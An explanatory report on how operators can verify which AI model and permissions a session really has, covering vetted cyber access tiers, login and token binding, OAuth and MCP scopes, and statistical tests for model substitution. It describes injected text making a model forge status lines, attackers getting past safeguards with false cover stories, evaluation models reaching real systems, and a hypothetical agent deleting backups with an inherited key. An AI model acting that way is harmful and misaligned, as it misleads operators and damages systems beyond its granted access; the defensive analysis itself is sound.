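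An AI model may be able to imitate an indicator with plain text, because its output already appears on the operator's screen. It can write "Model: GPT-6 Sol. Mode: read-only" in the middle of an answer, either by mistake or because a file or web page it read contained an instruction to do so. The risk is greater in a command-line tool, where the agent's output and the tool's own messages share one window. Control codes in terminal output can colour text and move the cursor, so if the tool doesn't filter them, the agent's output could overwrite the tool's status line.

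Operating systems faced this problem decades ago, when a program could draw a false login screen and collect passwords. Their remedy was the trusted path, a channel between the user and the core of the system that ordinary programs can neither intercept nor imitate. On Windows, an administrator can require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in. The system handles that key combination, so a false login screen never receives it and the real one appears. This protects only users who remember to press the keys. A false screen that asks for the password directly will still fool anyone who doesn't notice that the usual step is missing, much as the bank's customers did not notice that their pictures were missing.

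An AI tool would need a part of the screen that only the client software can draw on, and a key or command that the client handles before any input reaches a model. The client would have to take the model's name and the permissions from response fields and its own settings, never from the text of an answer. The agent must also be unable to edit those settings or the client itself, which is hard to ensure when the agent runs with the developer's authority. These measures secure only the last step, from client to screen, so if the reseller has already changed the model's name, the screen will still show the false name.

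### Designing an indicator that people act on

Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings of problems over passive signs that all is well. In their conference slides, they compare an "engine OK" light with a "check engine" light, and drivers don't watch for the first to go out. By the same reasoning, when a session falls back to another model, the interface should mark the change at the point in the answer where it happened, with a note on what the change affects, for example that the new model has not seen the earlier reasoning. It should also keep the current model's name on display for someone who returns later.

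The notice should appear where the operator is about to act. People judged websites by the page rather than the frame around it, which suggests putting the notice in the conversation, but that is also where a model can most easily forge one. An approval prompt avoids this problem because the agent is waiting and the client can draw the prompt over everything else. The prompt could name the model that proposed the command, the permissions in force and the system that the command will affect. Current prompts often omit the affected system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

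If the operator requires a certain property, the tool should stop when that property is missing. The analyst's company could specify that only one named model may propose changes to production code, and her client would then block such a command after a fallback to another model. The company should make that decision firmly and in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants who could set each standing rule to "allow", "ask" or "never" chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in that group.

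The main objection to these indicators is alarm fatigue. People who see many warnings stop reading them, so every new notice weakens the others. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but someone who nearly always answers yes has little reason to read the next one. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Users could also come to ignore or disable a notice that appears at every change of model, particularly since classifiers sometimes flag legitimate work.

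The objection is strong against frequent interruptions but weaker against rare ones. In Yan's experiment, the group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and still let more through, so having fewer prompts was not enough. The subject of the prompts also matters. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A tool could therefore mark a fallback beside the answer during routine work, and interrupt the analyst only when the new model is about to do something her company has reserved for another model.

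## How access tiers are tied to verified people

A provider has to verify an operator's identity before relaxing a model's safeguards for her, and then recognise her on every request. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

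Tying an access tier to a verified person takes five steps. The applicant proves her identity, for example with a passport and a selfie. The provider binds a login method to her account so that it can recognise her later. It then decides whether she qualifies for a tier and, if she does, issues a credential that carries the approval, such as an API key or a login token. Finally, it checks the credential on each request. A serious fault in any one step can let the wrong person in.

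### Separate ratings for identity and login

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known scales for rating these steps in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). The guidelines apply to people who use government systems, but private companies use the same terms. The Identity Assurance Level rates how confident a service can be in someone's identity. The Authentication Assurance Level rates how hard it is for anyone else to log in as that person. The Federation Assurance Level covers logins that one system passes to another, such as when a company's single sign-on confirms an employee's identity to another application. Each scale runs from 1 to 3.

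NIST introduced the separate ratings in the previous revision, and NIST's *Change Log* gives strong pseudonymous authentication as an example of why they are needed. A bug hunter known only by a nickname could log in with a hardware key that nobody can copy. The service would be nearly certain that the same key was being used again, but would know nothing about her legal identity. The analyst's company could have the opposite problem if its API key sits in a settings file that forty employees can read. OpenAI has checked the company's business details, but couldn't tell which employee was using the key.

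The scales do not rate whether a well-identified person should have access to a model that writes exploits. NIST also acknowledges that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or API access on a person's behalf, which are the usual ways coding agents and automated jobs reach a model.

### How OpenAI checks individuals and organisations

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must secure their accounts before they can start the identity check, in which OpenAI looks at their passport. They need a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical FIDO2 security key whose private key cannot be copied off the device. When an applicant registers the security key, it also signs a statement of its model, so OpenAI can reject models it doesn't accept. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

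This order protects the link between the person and the login. If she later removes her only qualifying key, she can lose her approval and has to repeat the identity check, so an intruder who swapped her key for a weaker login would not keep the tier. Account recovery is often the weak point in such schemes, but here OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the login, and a saved recovery key works only after a 48-hour wait. As a result, someone who loses every key may permanently lose the account.

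For an organisation, OpenAI checks the business and leaves most decisions about people to the organisation's administrators. An owner must first enable Daybreak for an analyst's project, which cannot be the default one. To get reduced refusals, her request must then carry a key from that project, name an approved model and set access_programs.cyber to "daybreak_blue". She can set the field to "standard" for jobs that don't need reduced refusals.

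Even organisations in the Red tier need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classifies as a critical cybersecurity risk. Access is usually restricted to an allowlist of IP addresses, so a thief who copied an organisation's API key would also have to send requests through its network. The allowlist cannot distinguish between employees who share an office connection, because the address identifies only the network.

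### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single access level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and exploit development, and Specialized Access extends this work to systems such as power grids. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's.

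| Tier | Who can apply | What the provider reviews | Login and credential rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Identity or business details, intended use | Hardware key for individuals; enabled project for API use |
| Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Separate eligibility review | Enforced single sign-on; address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber |
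| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business details, description of the work | Multi-factor login; API keys that last at most seven days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of security testing | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Also single sign-on and malware protection |

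A testing firm can support a Red Team application with a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability, or with a recognised accreditation. Anthropic wants evidence that it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic relies on the applicant's attestation that it runs background checks, but its console enforces the rules on API keys by keeping a workspace inactive until the workspace complies. Anthropic's instructions on API keys conflict. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they replace the keys every seven days, but also says that the tier requires API keys to be turned off.

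In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application to the programme within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand is causing delays. It now also accepts applications from companies that build defensive products on its models, provided their customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login and will not allow long-lived API keys.

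### One model released as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic uses model names to separate vetted users from everyone else. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is the public version. High-risk cybersecurity requests to Fable fall back to Opus 4.8, and most biology research falls back to Opus 5. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer of these restrictions. The two perform almost identically on work that rarely triggers the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

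Even so, an operator cannot tell from the name Mythos exactly which safeguards apply. The cyber safeguards depend on the tier, and the biology safeguards stay in place under the cyber programme because biologists have a separate verification programme. The model may therefore refuse different requests in two sessions labelled "Mythos 5.2". The name also does not show that Anthropic has vetted the customer for the cyber programme. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that any Claude Enterprise customer can use the model through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities.

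Anthropic can give the same model a different name when its safeguards differ, but OpenAI uses the name GPT-6 Sol under both standard and reduced safeguards. The difference is in the project's settings and the request. OpenAI gives its specialist models their own names because it has trained them further. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work.

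### How the account holder sees her tier

Individual Daybreak users can check their status on an eligibility page, and Codex users whose company has enabled access can see it in their settings. The Codex app also has a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. For API access, the organisation's owner sees a setting for each project. These displays show what OpenAI has approved or enabled, but an individual answer may still come with standard safeguards. For one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI warns that seeing it in the model list or getting an ordinary reply from it does not confirm that Daybreak is on.

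OpenAI therefore suggests asking the model for a working exploit of a published 2025 flaw in React, a widely used web framework, and running it only on a local machine. If the model builds the exploit, the account probably has reduced refusals. OpenAI does not guarantee this result even for a correctly configured account, so a refusal does not show that the account lacks them.

Anthropic notifies approved customers by email. One such email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which a customer posted online, gives the approved organisation's identifier and says that the customer's other organisations must apply separately. Administrators can see in Anthropic's console how many workspaces have active access and, for the higher tiers, how many seats are in use. All of an organisation's workspaces lose access while it is over its seat limit. Every administrator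 of the organisation counts as a seat, so appointing one more could suspend the whole red team's access.

### What a successful check establishes

When a request passes every check, the provider knows that the sender controls a credential it issued to a vetted person or organisation. It does not know who is typing, what they intend, or whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm in their application that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the login process does not check that this approval was given.

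Anthropic's approval of an individual covers only that person, but she shows her passport only when she applies. She could later share the account by letting a friend use an open session or by selling access. A hardware key makes remote sharing harder because it has to be present at login, but she could still log in and then let someone else use the keyboard.

Some approvals cover a whole team. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, and the administrator cannot limit it to security staff, so employees in marketing, for example, get the same reduced safeguards. OpenAI says its early pilot also let enterprises request access "for their entire team by default". But under Daybreak, an owner chooses particular users or projects, and in Anthropic's higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application may have a seat.

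A thief who copied the analyst's API key would presumably get her access tier. If a company replaces its key every seven days and disables the old one, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. That limits the damage but leaves plenty of time for an attack.

Coercion defeats all of these checks, because an employee under threat or a company under orders from its government presents genuine credentials from the usual device and network. The provider can only consider the risk before it grants approval, or look for suspicious requests afterwards. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed grounds for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert its capabilities or compel it to give access. A later version of the page omits this list, though Anthropic may well still apply the same criteria.

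### What passkeys and sender-bound tokens repair

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on a phone, in a password manager or on a hardware key, and the user logs in by using it to sign a fresh challenge from the website. The browser will use the passkey only on the site it belongs to, so an attacker who puts a perfect copy of OpenAI's login page at another address gets nothing they can reuse. In a study by Schechter and colleagues, bank customers typed their passwords even though the signs of a genuine site were missing. With a passkey, the browser checks the site, so the protection doesn't depend on the user's attention.

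A passkey protects only the login. After login, the server gives the browser or coding tool a token to send with later requests, and a thief who copies the token does not need the passkey. API keys have the same weakness and require no login.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an internet standard from 2023, addresses copied tokens by binding each one to its sender. It works as follows:

1. The analyst's tool generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
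2. The server that issues her token puts a hash of the public key in it.
3. With each request, the tool sends a short signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The receiving server checks that the signature matches the key to which the token is bound.

If a thief finds the token in a log file, his requests fail because he cannot sign the statements. A copied statement is also of little use to him, because it works only briefly and for the same method and address, and the server can refuse an identifier it has already seen. But malware on the analyst's machine or a colleague at her desk could have her tool sign new statements. DPoP ties a token to a key, so it cannot identify the person using that key or prevent coercion.

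Anthropic recommends a different replacement for long-lived keys, described in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A customer's identity provider confirms the identity of an automated job, and Anthropic then issues a short-lived credential with limited scope, so there is no permanent key to store or steal. A copied credential would still work until it expired unless it was bound to its sender, and an intruder who controlled the customer's identity provider could obtain new ones.

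### The dispute over vetting

The case for vetting is that a cover story can easily get past a model's safeguards. RSA, a security company, cites an Anthropic report on a state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's agent against roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got around the safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security-testing organisations. Under the current programmes, making that claim in a prompt would not give them a less restricted tier. They could still steal an approved firm's credentials or set up a front company. But a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work before Anthropic will consider it for Red Team Access. These requirements would slow an attacker down and leave names for investigators to follow. There seem to be no public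 figures on how much misuse they deter.

One objection to verifying people is the loss of privacy. Persona, the identity-verification firm, holds applicants' identity documents and selfies, while Anthropic sets the rules for how they are used and how long they are kept. Anthropic also requires nearly everyone in its cyber programme to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, and the stored prompts may describe unfixed flaws. Security researchers who work under a nickname would presumably have to reveal who is behind it, because the name on their evidence must match the person Anthropic is verifying. The strong pseudonymous login that NIST describes would avoid this, but a provider that didn't know people's names could not easily stop someone it had banned from returning under a new pseudonym.

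Vetting also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and individuals cannot apply for the highest tiers of either company. Anthropic's October criteria called for more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and included the applicant's legal and regulatory environment as a factor. A competent researcher could therefore be rejected because of her country, whatever her record. Losing access may be a considerable loss. Anthropic says that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found for an unnamed security firm were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested.

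False positives, where legitimate users are blocked, are the objection with the most concrete evidence. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Defenders need approval to avoid those refusals, and the approval process also makes mistakes. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had had access to Daybreak Blue for over a month when a technical fault removed it. OpenAI asked him to verify again and then found him ineligible. OpenAI's help page confirms that some individuals lost access because of an OpenAI error. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, who describes himself as a certified bug bounty hunter, reports that his identity check kept failing and starting over.

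These accounts come from the users themselves and don't show how common such failures are or whether OpenAI had a good reason for a particular refusal. Applicants can't find out either, because OpenAI's support staff aren't allowed to explain the checks behind a decision. Staff also aren't allowed to override it. A full explanation could help a fraudster prepare a better application, but a check can also fail for a trivial reason. OpenAI's advice on a similar check for API organisations lists blurry and expired documents among the common causes. I think having a person review refusals and give at least a general reason would answer much of this objection without lowering the standard for approval.

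Better classifiers would also reduce the number of people who need vetting. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If that holds up, some researchers who were blocked by the older classifiers can now do their work without verifying their identity.

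## How an operator can check what a session is permitted to do

OpenAI leaves the tools and environment to the customer, so an access tier does not determine a session's permissions. An analyst with Daybreak Blue can get a working exploit but cannot send it anywhere if he works in a container without a network connection. A colleague in marketing has standard safeguards, but if his terminal has an administrator's cloud key, his agent could delete the customer database. The safeguards would probably not stop it, because deleting a database is an ordinary administrative request.

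OpenAI enforces the tier on its own servers, after vetting the applicant. The operating system, the cloud service and the code host each enforce part of the session permissions, and OpenAI usually can't see their rules.

### Scopes and token introspection

Many services that let software act for a person use a standard called OAuth. Suppose the analyst wants her agent to read reports in the company's bug tracker. She logs in to an authorization server, which shows her what access the agent's tool is requesting. If she agrees, the server gives the tool an access token, so she never gives the tool her password. The tool sends the token with each request to the bug tracker. The token's scopes are named permissions such as "read" or "write", and the bug tracker should reject any request outside them.

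The tool can get the scopes when it receives the token, but it may not be able to check later whether the token is still valid, because OAuth treats a token's contents as opaque to the software that carries it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines how the service that receives the token can send it to the authorization server and get back a short record. In the sample record, the token is active, the user is "jdoe", the scopes are "read write dolphin", and the token expires 100 minutes after issue. The record also identifies the software that requested the token and the service it is for. Each service defines its own scopes, so the analyst would need the documentation to find out what "dolphin" allows or how much "write" includes.

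Only authorised callers may use introspection, so she would probably have to ask an administrator to run it. The answer can also mislead her. The server may give different callers different lists of scopes, and if a caller isn't allowed to ask about a token, the server reports it as inactive without giving a reason. A service that caches earlier answers may keep accepting a token after the server has revoked it. Each lookup covers only one token, so it doesn't show the session's other credentials.

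### Permissions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. The agent reaches a tool, such as a bug tracker, through a program called an MCP server. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but servers that offer it over the web should use OAuth and must reject any token issued for a different server. If the agent attempts something beyond its token's scopes, the server should return the error "insufficient_scope" and list the scopes that the action needs.

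After this refusal, software acting for a user should request a new token that combines the missing scopes with those it requested earlier. The specification lets the authorization server decide whether to ask the user first. A session that began with read access could therefore gain write access later, and a label shown at the start would be out of date.

The token covers only the connection to the MCP server, which then has to log in to the bug tracker separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP has not fully standardised this second login, which often relies on custom code. An MCP server could accept a read-only token from the analyst while holding an administrator's key to the bug tracker. MCP servers that run on her own machine and communicate directly with the tool don't use the OAuth scheme.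 They take credentials from their environment, usually whatever keys the program that started them had.

### Credentials that name the person, the agent and the limits

An OAuth record can identify the user and the software, but not necessarily the particular agent or its task. Many agents use their user's login, so the service's records don't show whether the user or the agent acted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the ID token that existing login systems issue for a person. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and can state the agent's goal, its limits and when the permission expires. A code host that receives all three can check that a known person authorised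 this agent for this work. If the delegation token uses hashes, the host can also detect when a thief has attached it to another agent, because the hash of that agent's ID token won't match.

The limits can restrict tasks, such as drafting a report, or resources, such as particular folders and databases. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit exactly, but it is poorly suited to limiting open-ended tasks. Plain language describes tasks better, but a model has to interpret it, and a malicious instruction in a file can mislead the model. South and colleagues therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation, with a model translating the user's wishes into formal rules that the user then reviews. In their example, a user allows access to the "projectAlpha" directories but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies "financials2023". The user would need to check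 whether the rule also covers a financial folder created the following year.

Payment systems can limit an agent to a single transaction. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates that contain a hash of the transaction, so a mandate for one purchase can't authorise another. The paper's own protocol checks each transaction against a spending limit and a running total before issuing a credential that works once. This approach suits purchases, where the buyer can approve the exact amount and recipient, much better than debugging, where nobody can list the necessary commands in advance.

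Standards bodies are still working on the general case. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a possible NIST project and asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November 2026 the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments, and a draft project description was still to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The project would start with agents inside companies, where OAuth already works fairly well. South finds larger gaps where an agent crosses between organisations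 or serves several people with different permissions. Agents that operate a browser by clicking on the screen bypass API permissions.

### A "read only" session that deletes backups

Suppose the analyst switches her coding tool to read-only mode and asks the agent why a nightly job failed. The status line changes to "read only". The following could then happen:

1. The tool turns off its file-editing function but leaves the shell available, so that the agent can read logs.
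2. The shell inherits the settings of the terminal that started it. These include a cloud key from last month's deployment, which can write to production storage and delete from it.
3. The agent concludes that the job failed because the storage was full, and runs the cloud provider's command-line program to delete old files. The old files are the company's backups.
4. The program finds the key and signs the request with it. The cloud service checks the signature and the key's permissions, finds both in order, and deletes the files.

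The status line still shows "read only", and the tool did block the one function the setting controls. A stricter tool might run the shell in a sandbox that blocks all writes to the local disk. The deletion would still succeed if the sandbox allowed network connections, because the request changes nothing on the analyst's machine.

A session's effective permission is everything it can reach through its tools and inherited credentials. To work it out, the analyst would list each credential that the session can use, find out what the enforcing service allows with it, and remove whatever a sandbox or firewall blocks. She would then combine the results. For her session, they might look like this:

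| Route to a change | Effect of the read-only setting | What limits the route |
|---|---|---|
| File-editing function | Blocks it | The tool |
| Cloud program run from the shell | None | The cloud service's policy for the inherited key |
| MCP server for the bug tracker | May hide functions that write | The credential that the MCP server holds |
| Code pushed from the shell to a branch that deploys automatically | None | The code host's rules for the branch |

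Automatic deployment is easy to overlook. An agent that only has permission to push code can still change production, because the deployment system makes the change with its own key.

A display computed from the tool's settings covers the file-editing function but misses most other permissions. The cloud key's policy is stored with the cloud provider, and an administrator can change it during the session. The tool may not even have a complete list of keys. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may use them to gain further privileges. The session's effective permissions can therefore grow as the agent works. A better tool could query each service and display the results, but only for the credentials it had found. The display can also overstate access, showing "full access" when the key allows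 only reading, but that mistake does less harm.

### Environments labelled "test"

The label "test" usually describes an environment's purpose, while its isolation depends on its network connections and credentials. The analyst's test copy of the web service might still contain the production database's address, or a key that can be used to email real customers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during evaluations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew.

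Someone can thus apply a wrong label in good faith, and a signed receipt that records whether a session is production or evaluation would repeat the error if its issuer believed the label. A false "test" label can be worse than no label, because anyone who relies on it will take risks they would avoid in production.

### Checking with the service that enforces the limit

The analyst can start by using the session's own credentials to query the service that enforces its permissions. On Amazon's cloud, for example, one command returns the identity behind the key the shell is using. She should run it in the agent's shell, because her browser may be logged in under a different identity. A policy simulator estimates whether the returned identity is allowed to delete from a given storage area. A query changes nothing, so she can ask about actions too dangerous to try, but a simulator may not account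 for every rule that would apply to a real request.

An operator can have the session attempt an action, which tests all the rules along that action's route together. She should first have it try a permitted read by the same route, since otherwise she might mistake a broken connection for a refusal. To test writing, she could have the session write an empty file with a unique name to production storage, which would do no harm if it succeeded. To test deletion, she could create a disposable file from an administrator's account and have the session try to delete it.

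If a test write succeeds, the session isn't read-only, whatever the status line shows. If it fails, the operator needs to know why. A permission refusal from the storage service shows that the limit works for that action, on that resource, at that moment. An expired-token error doesn't show whether the session's scopes allow writes. If the tool blocked the command or the model declined to run it, the request never reached the service, and another command might get through. When testing an MCP server, the operator also has to decline any request for wider scopes after the refusal, or the test could give the session write access.

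She can also check isolation by having the test environment try to reach the production database and an internet address she controls. Both attempts should fail. One blocked web request doesn't prove isolation, because the environment may still allow other connections, such as downloads from a software package registry.

The enforcing service's log should then contain the attempt, with the credential, the action and the decision. The unique file name makes the entry easy to find. The agent's transcript is less reliable, because it may omit what a script did after the agent started it, and an agent with shell access may be able to edit a transcript stored on the same machine. If the log lists the analyst and not a separate agent identity, the session is using her credentials and may have all of her access. If there is no entry, the request may not have reached the service, or logging may be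 off. Some cloud services record access to individual files only if the customer turns that on. The log covers only what the session attempted, so it won't show that the agent has permission to delete if it has never tried to.

Checking one key this way takes minutes, but a developer's laptop may hold dozens, so starting the session with fewer keys is usually easier. The analyst could run the agent in a container that inherits none of her keys, can connect only to the model and the test copy, and holds a short-lived key issued to the agent. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises developers to enforce independent file and network boundaries and review each proposed tool call against the approved scope. If the review is unavailable, the action should not go ahead.

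Tight limits can interrupt the work. South points out that permissions granted to a flexible agent in advance have to cover whatever it might need, which conflicts with giving it the least access it needs. The analyst will sometimes set the limits too tightly and have to widen them. When production is within reach, this is better than setting them too loosely, because she can add a missing permission in a few minutes but may never recover a deleted backup.

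## Identifying a model from its answers

An operator can check a permission in the log of the service that enforces it, but she has no independent log of which model ran. Models answer the same questions differently, though, so she can often tell them apart by running a statistical test on their answers.

### Asking the model for its name

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it, because a language model can't inspect the server it runs on. It generates its name, like any other text, from patterns in its training data and from the system prompt. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that give another model's name when asked directly, name the wrong company as their creator, or send users to another model's documentation. An endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) can therefore return the wrong name even when the provider is serving the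 model it advertises.

A dishonest endpoint can easily give the expected answer when asked which model it is. Cai and colleagues added a line to the system prompts of three models, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2, telling each that it was Meta's LLaMA. The models then gave their true identity much less often, though a few answers contradicted the instruction, for example by naming Mistral AI as the developer. Without the added line, the models gave only their family and developer, and their answers about details such as size or precision were right less than 5% of the time. A reseller that replaced a large Llama model with a small one could therefore pass this test without changing the system prompt, since both would give Llama as their identity.

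### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor learns more from how a model behaves. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes a behavioural fingerprint as the pattern of a model's responses to a chosen set of prompts, which an auditor can compare with the patterns of known models. A model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The auditor therefore has to collect many answers and compare how often each one occurs.

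Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects answers from the endpoint under test and from a reference, which is a copy of the model that she trusts. The null hypothesis is that, for the chosen prompts, both give every possible answer with the same probability. To test it, she measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

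MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues prefer a version that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the reference and the endpoint serve the same model in the same way, a reference answer and an endpoint answer are on average as similar as two answers from the same source, and the distance is zero apart from random variation.

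Suppose the analyst asks a trusted reference four times for a random number between 1 and 100 and gets 42, 42, 42 and 37. Her reseller's endpoint returns 47, 47, 47 and 42. For one-token answers, k is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise.

1. Among the reference's answers, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, so the first average is 0.5.
2. Among the endpoint's answers, 3 of the 6 pairs match, which also gives 0.5.
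3. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each side, 3 match, which gives 0.1875.
4. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625.

To interpret this distance, she needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce, so she runs a permutation test. She pools the eight answers, splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculates the distance for each split. If both sides serve the same model, her original split should be no more likely than any other to give a large distance. Of the 70 possible splits, 10 give a distance of at least 0.625, so the p-value is 10/70, or 0.14. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so she can't reject the null hypothesis that both sides serve the same model.

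If she collects eight answers from each side and finds the same proportions, the distance is 0.77. Only 186 of the 12,870 possible splits give a distance at least that large, so the p-value falls to 0.014 and she can reject the null hypothesis. Real audits have too many splits to list, so the auditor tries a random sample, often a thousand.

The false-alarm rate of such a test is the probability of flagging an honest endpoint, and the auditor sets it through the threshold. The test's power is the probability of flagging an endpoint that does differ, and it rises with the number of answers and the difference between the models. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models were either quantized or watermarked, meaning that the provider had added a hidden statistical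 pattern to the text. The test nearly always detected a switch between unrelated models, but it detected a switch between close relatives, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, only about three times in four.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the team could run its own reference copies. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from it about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differed, but quantization or an incorrectly implemented setting could be the reason. Only two of the companies disclosed any changes of this kind. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider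 saw the results before publication.

### Why honest endpoints fail

Identifying a model from its answers is difficult mainly because honest providers don't all serve a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are), penalise repeated words, add default system prompts, store the weights at lower precision and run them on different hardware. Each choice changes the distribution of answers, so a test sensitive enough to detect a closely related substitute may also flag an honest provider.

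Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran several published tests on honest endpoints in six ordinary configurations, such as one with a customer-support prompt. The model equality test wrongly flagged 29 of 30. Their own method, which they were comparing with these tests, flagged none. They had to adapt the model equality test to the task, so its developers might have got fewer false alarms.

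Bruckner found a similar problem when he compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's API were 0.392 apart on his scale, while the typical distance between two different models was 0.463. Such gaps can occur without substitution, since a cloud service may run a different version of the weights or a different serving system.

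A composite null hypothesis accepts a range of legitimate configurations instead of one. In their 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues used two references, one at full precision and one at 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. A wider range produces fewer false alarms but also lets more substitutes through.

### Allowing for legitimate settings

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a composite null hypothesis. Their method looks for partial substitution, in which a provider passes some requests to a cheaper model and answers the rest honestly. A changed setting tends to shift all of the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most of them alone and adds a few that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. The test has four steps:

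1. The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and calculates the probability it would have given to each token of each answer. From these she gets a score for how unlikely the answer is compared with what the model would typically write, in standard deviations.
2. She finds the single temperature at which the scores come closest to averaging zero across the batch. This removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings.
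3. She counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. She compares the count with a threshold. To set it, she has already run the same procedure on honest answers from her own copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and taken the highest of their limits.

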